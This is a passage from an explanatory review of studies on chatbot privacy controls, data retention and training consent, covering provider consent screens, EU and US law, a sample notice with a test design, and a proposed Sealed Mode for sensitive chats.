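*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* tested descriptions of privacy controls on 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant considered four of nine controls, such as a delete button or a training opt-out. For each one, they imagined a chatbot with that control and rated how it would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel and how helpful the chatbot would be. They also explained their ratings in writing.

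People were least willing to use "local-only processing", which keeps processing on the user's device. The odds of a higher willingness rating were about a quarter of those for the delete button. Technically, it is one of the strongest protections on the list, because a message that never leaves the device can't become part of a company's records. But 33 people were unsure what it meant. One thought it let them "pick up the convo on another device", another that it made the chatbot faster, and a third that it stopped the chatbot from using knowledge in the cloud. Some who understood it expected a less capable chatbot.

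People felt least protected by the training opt-out. Some didn't know whether training affected only their own chatbot or everyone's. Others hadn't realized the company might train on their conversations until they saw the opt-out, and they doubted it would work.

People felt less protected by the memory switch than by a delete button, but expected the chatbot to be about as helpful with either, because remembering earlier conversations would make its support more personal. One person said they wanted their secrets kept but also wanted a relationship with the chatbot, which would be impossible if it forgot everything.

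All these comparisons are with the delete button, so a low score doesn't mean that people would prefer a chatbot without the control. Misreadings are probably more common than the study suggests, because participants had a definition of each control in front of them and the study excluded anyone who failed to pick out the correct definition at least twice.

### Who measured what

| Test | People | Understanding | Concern | Stated intention | Behaviour |
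|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatun and colleagues, own traffic | 35 | No | One general question on privacy | Keeping devices, blocking connections | No |
| Khatun and colleagues, invented reports | 132 | No | Yes | Keeping devices, blocking connections | No |
| Seymour and colleagues | 3 households | Interviews | Interviews | Interviews | Firewall use, and changes that people described |
| Seymour and Such | 1,290 | Explanations in people's own words | Yes | No | No |
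| Label purchase experiment | 180 | No | No | No | Choices with real consequences |
| Vetrivel and colleagues | Market data | No | No | No | Sales |
| Chatbot panel | 10 | Surveys before and after | Comments during tasks | No | Masking and settings, recorded as they happened |
| Emotional support survey | 354 | Written reasons | How protected people would feel | Willingness to use the chatbot | No |

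The best record of what people do with a chatbot comes from ten students handling invented data. The survey of 354 people provides much better evidence of attitudes, but it can't show how many people would use a control when they were upset and wanted an answer.

### When people have given up

People who have given up on privacy can look satisfied in a survey. In Khatun and colleagues' experiment, 130 people answered an open question about whether the report they saw matched their expectations, and 77 said it did. For 41 of the 77, it matched something they already knew, but 15 described the data sharing as normal or unavoidable. One wrote that users are "almost never given a choice but to accept" the terms. Eleven of the 15 had seen the report with more advertising traffic.

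Chatbot users can feel the same way. In the emotional support survey, 59 people (16.7%) thought no control could give them meaningful protection, and 121 (34.2%) doubted controls would work as promised. One compared deleting a chat to deleting a Facebook account and said, "I can't make them delete their copy."

These doubts are partly reasonable, since users can't check whether a company has deleted something. But someone who concludes that nothing works has no reason to turn off training before sending a message or to leave out her name, though both would help.

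Seymour and colleagues warn, citing earlier research, that people who learn about data collection without getting a way to limit it may feel more helpless. The households in their own study showed little sign of this. The man who changed his shopping habits had said at the start that his data was "out of control now". He still thought the data already online was too big a problem to handle, but he had found something he could do about future purchases. The mother felt more in control, and the father's feelings hadn't changed. But these were volunteers with a researcher checking in on them, and someone reading a notice alone might react differently.

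### Reassurance without protection

A more serious objection is that disclosure can make people feel safer without making them safer. In Khatun and colleagues' experiment, 16 of the 65 people who commented on the report with less advertising traffic said it showed less than they had expected. Some were relieved, although the figures were invented. A company could produce the same relief with accurate figures by choosing which ones to show.

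The amount of data is also a poor guide to what it reveals. Both reports showed 842 kilobytes going from the device to its manufacturer, enough for about seven minutes of intelligible speech at 16 kilobits per second.

One student in the panel study opted out of training, switched off memory and then stopped masking personal details. He reasoned that the company had promised not to train on his chats and would lose a lot of money if it broke its word. He may have been right about training, but the opt-out doesn't stop OpenAI from storing a chat or letting staff read it to investigate abuse. Another student said she would opt out, but left training on after reading a description of the setting that was consistent with ChatGPT's own.

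The panel could also lead users to trust it too much. The researchers had designed it to ignore some sensitive information, such as health and financial details, and a note in the panel warned that it might miss things. Four students noticed details it had missed, such as a bank account number, or realised there might be some, but did nothing. Only one looked for such details and removed them.

In the emotional support survey, 116 people (32.8%) said that privacy controls, especially deletion, would let them be more open with a chatbot. One said that being able to delete an account would give them the freedom to "literally say whatever I want". Malki and colleagues found that many people wrongly expect deletion to undo training. If those people also say more because they can delete it later, the delete button could lead to more sensitive material being used in training. The survey cites earlier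 work on this "control paradox", in which people who have more control over their data take greater risks with it.

But reassurance is sometimes justified. Some people in Al-Ameen and colleagues' study expected permanent storage when the company's policy didn't allow it, and accurate information should make people like them less worried. Being more open may also help someone who uses a chatbot to cope with depression, and they may reasonably decide that this is worth some risk. Lower concern is therefore a poor measure of whether a disclosure worked, unless researchers also check that people's beliefs have become more accurate.

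Masking has the advantage of working even if the user's beliefs about retention are wrong. The panel checked messages inside the browser, so a social security number that a student replaced with a label never reached the chatbot's servers, where it could have been stored, read or used for training.

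## How should a chatbot tell users about retention and training?

Providers already publish most of the facts that chatbot users get wrong. Anthropic's help page *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that switching training off doesn't affect models the company has already trained. A user who expects otherwise has probably never seen the page, because nothing directs her to it when she uploads a photo or presses delete. A better notice could consist mostly of such facts, chosen to correct common mistakes and shown while users can still act on them.

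### What to tell people

The errors in the earlier studies suggest most of the content:

| What users get wrong | What the provider should tell them |
|---|---|
| Just over half of the people in the UK survey expected a model to lose what it had learned from chats they deleted | Deleting a chat doesn't change a model we have already trained |
| 36.0% expected the same from switching training off | Switching this off covers future training only |
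| 76.4% expected the company to erase its copy immediately | The date by which we will erase our copy |
| Some users think the memory feature is a kind of training | Memory and training have separate switches |
| Most had never thought about staff reading chats | Who may read a chat, why, and how long we then keep it |
| Some would ask the chatbot to delete a conversation | Where to find the delete button |

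The last two rows matter to users as well as researchers. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), about half of the participants wanted to know who could access their conversations. Some wanted industry standards that would make such information easier to find.

Exceptions are harder to explain, because a notice that lists all of them will be too long to read. It is reasonable to mention an exception at the start if it can override the user's own deletion, as a court order or a safety investigation can. If an exception depends on something the user does, such as clicking thumbs up, the explanation belongs beside that button. OpenAI can wait to explain its exception for Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, until a user joins.

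A chatbot should tell users when a retention period starts as well as how long it lasts. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic promised users who declined training its "existing 30-day data retention period", but didn't mention that the 30 days start when the user deletes a chat.

Labels can mislead too. Christakis points out that the common label "improve" can cover training new models, adjusting existing ones, building safety filters and analysing how people use the product. Someone may object to one of these and not the others. OpenAI lets some users "lock" chats, which suggests more protection than it provides. Locking hides a chat from the sidebar and search, but the account's training setting still applies to it.

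A chatbot should describe saved history, memory, training and human review on separate lines, and let users turn each of the first three on or off separately. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) argues that users should never have to allow training to get chat history. Google still links the two in Gemini.

### What smart-home power users asked for

The most detailed wish list comes from *Nobody's Happy* (Park, Lenhart and colleagues, 2023), a study based on ten online focus groups held in August 2021 with 32 smart-home owners. The researchers chose people who used several kinds of device and had already taken steps to protect their privacy, such as keeping devices out of private rooms.

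Participants wanted a short, standard label on the box, in the app and on the website, and a reason for each kind of data collection. One asked for "a little paragraph" explaining where his data was going and who would use it. Others wanted to know which company was behind a brand name, or to see on a map which countries their data reached. They wanted one place to check every device, alerts when a device contacted an unexpected server, and lists of servers to allow or block. Many preferred that their data never leave the house.

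Even this group struggled with raw detail. One man who read his own traffic logs said he had no idea which server was which. Participants thought most people would need a summary, with the details available to anyone who wanted them. They also complained that a label helps little when the choice is "take it or leave it".

Some of these requests, such as a map or a block list, make little sense for a chatbot because they would show only that the message went to the provider. The closest equivalent would be a record beside each chat showing when the company will delete the chat, whether it has copied the chat for training and whether anyone has read it. Christakis similarly recommends notifying users when a company sends their chat for human review, or keeping a log of who has had access. A company might reasonably delay the notice while it investigates an attacker.

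Park and colleagues recruited mostly through Reddit and Facebook groups, using an advert about giving consumers more control over their data, so their participants are a good source of ideas but a poor guide to what most people would use. Households in the Aretha study, for instance, had a firewall but hardly used it.

### When to tell them

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* cites earlier research that found notices support protective choices better when people see them while making a decision. For a chatbot, that means showing several short messages.

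Sign-up is the right time to ask whether chats may be used for training, because no chats exist yet. But a person signing up doesn't know that she will ask about a rash three months later, and she probably wants to get past the screen. OpenAI also lets people without an account switch training off, but it saves the choice only in that browser, so they would need to make it again on another device.

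A reminder before a user's first sensitive message would reach her while she can still decide whether to send it. The software would have to detect the sensitive content on her device, or the message would be sent before the warning appeared. The panel that Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo tested on students did this for names, phone numbers and similar details. Health information is harder to detect, because a message like "it itches at night" contains nothing that looks like personal data. A simpler version would appear only once, the first time a user uploads any photo or document. Showing it before every message would probably teach people to dismiss it.

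The feedback buttons need a separate explanation, because a click can override an opt-out. If a Gemini user has switched off Keep activity and then sends feedback, Google also receives the last 24 hours of her chats. If she rates a recipe in the evening, the chats sent could also include one from lunchtime in which she described a rash.

The deletion message should correct the mistakes about deletion in the table, and it can offer the training switch for the next chat.

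Users need to hear about a policy change inside the chatbot before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarises each revision since December 2024, which helps users who look for it. Old conversations need particular care. Anthropic's 2025 change applied to new and resumed chats, so adding one message to an old chat could bring it under the new rules.

### Anthropic's 2025 consent screen

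Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Anthropic announced the switch to opt-out consent on 28 August and showed existing users a pop-up. It first set a deadline of 28 September, then moved it to 8 October.

The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* criticised the pop-up as a dark pattern, a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. It had a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now", and a small training switch that was already on. Anyone who pressed "Accept" without noticing the switch allowed both training and storage for up to five years.

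Anthropic explained its policy in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). It said users could choose whether their chats were used for training and could change their minds at any time. New users would choose during sign-up. Anthropic said the chats would help future models with coding and reasoning, and would make its safety systems less likely to flag harmless conversations.

Christakis considers Anthropic's opt-out one of the more visible among the five chatbots in his study. The screen was well timed, since users saw it before they had to accept the change, but its switch was preset. Two buttons of equal size, "Train on my chats" and "Don't train on my chats", would have kept the advantages and removed most of the criticism, though they would probably have given Anthropic fewer chats.

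### Gemini's warning about reviewers

In February 2026, Christakis found that Gemini was the only chatbot in his study whose interface warned users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Anthropic puts its advice to be thoughtful about sharing health records and passwords on a help page, *Claude data privacy FAQ*.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains why human reviewers read chats. They judge whether Gemini's replies were inaccurate or harmful and write better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. They also help enforce Google's rules. Google says they see only a subset of chats.

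The main objection is that the warning leaves the problem with the user. Christakis cites a task force of European data protection authorities, whose report warned against making users responsible for a company's compliance. Gemini's design also encourages the detailed personal questions that the warning discourages. If the woman with the rash followed Google's advice strictly, she wouldn't ask Gemini about it.

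The warning would be more useful if it also told users how long Google keeps the chats that people read, and that a temporary chat stays away from the reviewers who help to improve its models (though staff may still read it for safety reasons). Both facts would fit in the space under the message box:

> People may read this chat. If they do, we keep it for up to three years, even if you delete it. To keep it out of training, use a temporary chat.

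### ChatGPT's data controls

OpenAI's training switch is labeled "Improve the model for everyone". Christakis thinks the choice is closer to a real preference than a forced trade, because users can switch training off without losing their history. The label also summarizes OpenAI's case for training by default.

According to Christakis, King and colleagues object to the label because it appeals to guilt. Refusing to improve something "for everyone" sounds selfish. The label also doesn't mention chats or training, so a user skimming her settings could fail to realise what it controls. "Train on my chats" would be shorter and clearer.

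*Position* (2025) calls providers' opt-out systems "deliberately complex and often ineffective". It is hard to tell from a settings page whether the complexity is deliberate, and OpenAI removed one obstacle in April 2024 when it separated the controls for chat history and training. Opting out is still complex, though, because voice mode and Codex have their own controls.

OpenAI's help page describes all of this accurately, but people will look for it only if they already suspect the setting exists, and most people in the UK survey didn't know they could opt out. Showing users the existing switch once, with a plainer label, would help more than adding another page of explanation.

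### Should the chatbot answer questions about itself?

Many users will ask the chatbot itself what happens to their data. On 23 February 2026, Christakis asked five chatbots about the risk that unpublished academic ideas could leak to other users. All five began by calling the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions that seemed inconsistent with that assessment. DeepSeek advised him to assume that other people might read anything he typed. Christakis thinks users will find such answers confusing, but he doesn't treat them as evidence of what the companies do, because language models can make false claims about themselves.

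*You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) lists the faults in a language model's answers to participants' questions about companies' privacy policies. Thirteen answers were incomplete, 12 left out information, 12 were too euphemistic, eight were generic and five contained invented material. One answer stated that PayPal underwent external audits of its anonymisation, which wasn't in the policy. Another told a user that the policy explained something "under the relevant sections". These are counts of faults, so they don't show how often answers were wrong. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) reports the same number of invented answers and some of the same examples, so the two papers are best read as one body of evidence.

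Some of these faults have simple causes. Several answers were incomplete because the software had downloaded only part of a policy. Others came from the model's general knowledge, and users were not told this. A provider can avoid both problems because it has the full text of its own policy and knows each user's settings.

A chatbot should answer questions about its data practices, using text that the provider has approved and keeps up to date, because what the model learned about the policy in training may be months old. The answer should show the user's current settings and link to the control that changes them. If no approved answer exists, the chatbot should say so and give the user a way to contact the company. If the user types "delete this chat", the software should open the same confirmation screen as the delete button.

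### What the law requires

European law already requires companies to tell users much of this. Under Article 13 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company collecting personal data must tell people why it wants the data, its legal basis for using it, who will receive it, and how long it will keep it or how it will decide that. Article 12 requires clear and plain language. If the company later wants to use the data for a different purpose, it must tell people first. EU consumer law also prohibits misleading omissions.

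Companies can meet the duty to state a purpose with very general wording. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists improving and developing its services as one purpose and gives new features as the example, but that line doesn't mention training.

The legal basis determines what choice the user gets. If a company relies on consent, the user has to do something to agree, so a switch that is already on doesn't count. A company can instead rely on its "legitimate interests" if the user's interests and rights don't override them. Users then have a right to object, and the company must tell them about it clearly, separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them.

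For users in the EU and the UK, Google relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with Gemini chats, and on consent to improve them with audio and live recordings. The Decoder argued that Anthropic's preset switch broke the GDPR because it wasn't valid consent, but that argument works only if Anthropic needed consent. Article 9 of the GDPR gives health details extra protection and usually requires explicit consent or another specific exception. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI.

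According to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), the United States had no general federal privacy law as of October 2025 and relied on a patchwork of state laws. California's is the most comprehensive, and all six companies that King and colleagues studied must comply with it. It requires companies to tell people, at or before collection, how they will use each kind of data and how long they will keep it. King and colleagues read the law as requiring one comprehensive privacy policy, but they found important facts scattered across linked notices and help pages, and questioned whether this complied.

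Some states also have laws on consumer health data. Anthropic added a separate health data policy in January 2026, but it covers only people in those states who connect outside health apps to Claude. Someone who only describes a rash in a chat is outside its stated scope.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices in any state, so a company that promises to delete chats must delete them. In 2024, FTC staff warned that a company could break the law by quietly rewriting its terms to allow AI training on data it already held. None of these rules requires a provider to correct a user's belief that deleting a chat changes the model.

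### A model notice and how to test it

Suppose an invented provider, Fernhill, trains on chats by default, as the large providers do. It could show this at sign-up, with the two switches underneath:

> We store each chat until you delete it, then erase our copy within 30 days unless a court orders us to keep it. We train our AI on your chats unless you switch this off. Neither switching it off nor deleting a chat changes a model we have already trained. Our staff may read chats that you report or that our safety system flags, and we keep those chats for two years even if you delete them. Memory is a separate feature that saves facts about you to use in later chats. Switching memory off doesn't switch off training.

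The notice is about a hundred words long and takes half a minute to read. Two more messages would appear later. Beside the feedback buttons:

> If you rate this reply, we may train on the whole chat, even if you have switched training off.

And when a user deletes a chat on 5 December:

> This chat is no longer in your history. We will erase our copy by 4 January. If we have already trained a model on it, deleting it won't change that model.

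The notice is accurate only if Fernhill erases its training copies along with the chat. A provider that keeps de-identified copies, as OpenAI does, would have to add a sentence about them.

A fair test would recruit people who use a chatbot at least monthly, without mentioning privacy. A computer would randomly show half of them the Fernhill notice and the other half an ordinary settings page. Everyone would then answer the question from the UK survey about what happens after a user switches training off, without being able to look back. In that survey, 54% chose the right answer. The number of people needed in each group to detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is

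*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two shares. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 54% to 70%, *p̄* is 0.62 and *n* is about 144, or 288 people in all. A rise of only five points would take about 1,540 people per group.

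Both groups would first read the UK survey's definition of training, or the researchers would need a new baseline.

A notice could improve the score on a single question just by making people suspicious, so the researchers should also ask one whose correct answer is reassuring, such as whether Fernhill keeps every deleted chat forever. People who understood the notice would answer no, while people it only alarmed might answer yes. Asking everyone again a week later would show what they remembered. If a quarter of them didn't return, the study would need to start with 192 people per group.

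The test should also measure whether people's settings match what they want. A rise in opt-outs isn't necessarily a success, since some people are happy to help train a model. The researchers could explain training in full, ask each person whether they would allow it, and compare the answer with their existing setting. For a real chatbot, only the provider can easily run this comparison.

### Protection that doesn't depend on reading

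Even if the notice raised the score to 70%, three in ten people would still answer incorrectly, and some of the others wouldn't act on what they knew. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with people who used chatbots for their mental health. They often advised others to read policies and adjust settings, but half hadn't changed basic settings themselves, including some they said would make them more comfortable.

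The simplest remedy is to leave training off until the user turns it on. King and colleagues recommend this, and also want companies to filter personal information out of chats by default. The public seems to agree. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, which Christakis cites, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information, and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training.

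The strongest argument against opt-in is that few people would switch training on. If only 7.1% did, the same share as had switched it off in the UK survey, a provider would lose more than nine-tenths of the chats it can now train on. Offering something in return might not help much. Tran and colleagues found that ChatGPT users were on average unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, even for a subscription worth $200 a month, though these are different data from chats. A screen that makes everyone choose, with neither answer preselected, would probably give providers more chats to train on than opt-in and fewer than opt-out.

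Shorter retention protects people from breaches, reviewers and court orders, because nobody can read a deleted chat. A few participants in the 2026 study of chatbot empathy wanted automatic deletion by default, and one suggested deleting chats after a few months or a year. Google already deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, so the idea is commercially practical. The drawback is that people lose old conversations they may want. A provider could ask before deleting them, or keep the history and delete its other copies sooner.

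When the model runs on the user's own device, the provider has no copy of the conversations, and there are no provider reviewers or adverts. Christakis notes that such models are usually smaller and less capable, and that most people lack the equipment and skills to install one. Running the model locally was also the least popular control in the emotional support survey.

In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis describes Sealed Mode, which is meant to give sensitive conversations similar protection on a company's servers. A provider would offer a clearly labelled space for health and wellbeing. It wouldn't train on these chats, apart from narrow safety exceptions defined in advance, and it wouldn't show adverts there or use the chats to choose adverts elsewhere. Anything the chatbot remembered would stay within that space, where the user could see and delete it. The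 provider would delete chats quickly by default. Staff could read them only in defined circumstances, and independent reviewers could check a tamper-proof record of access.

A temporary chat is already excluded from training and disappears from the history, but the chatbot can't refer back to it later. The woman with the rash may want to come back in two weeks and ask whether it looks better. Sealed Mode would let her do that without adding her skin condition to the chatbot's general memory.

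Christakis cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as evidence that this is possible. Both process requests on servers designed so that the company can't read the requests. But Apple's servers are built to keep nothing after they respond, while Sealed Mode has to keep the record of her rash for two weeks. The provider would need to store the record on her phone or encrypt it with a key that only she holds, and she could then lose the record if she lost the phone.

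Sealed Mode also depends on people being in it before they type something sensitive. Someone who mentions a rash while planning a holiday would be in an ordinary chat. The provider could detect the subject and offer to move the conversation, but by then it would have received the first message. It could avoid this by applying the sealed rules to every chat, but it would then give up much more training data and advertising.

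Letting fewer staff read conversations about mental health also creates a safety risk, because they may miss someone who is in danger or misusing the service. Christakis accepts exceptions for this, and the rules for those exceptions would largely determine how private the space was.

Finally, the Sealed Mode label could mislead. Like the delete button, a weak version could reassure people into sharing more sensitive material than they would in an ordinary chat. Christakis therefore wants independent checking, but leaves open whether it should be a public commitment by the company, a technical certificate or a seal overseen by regulators. A company's own commitment would be the quickest to introduce, but users would again have to take the company's word for what happens on its servers.
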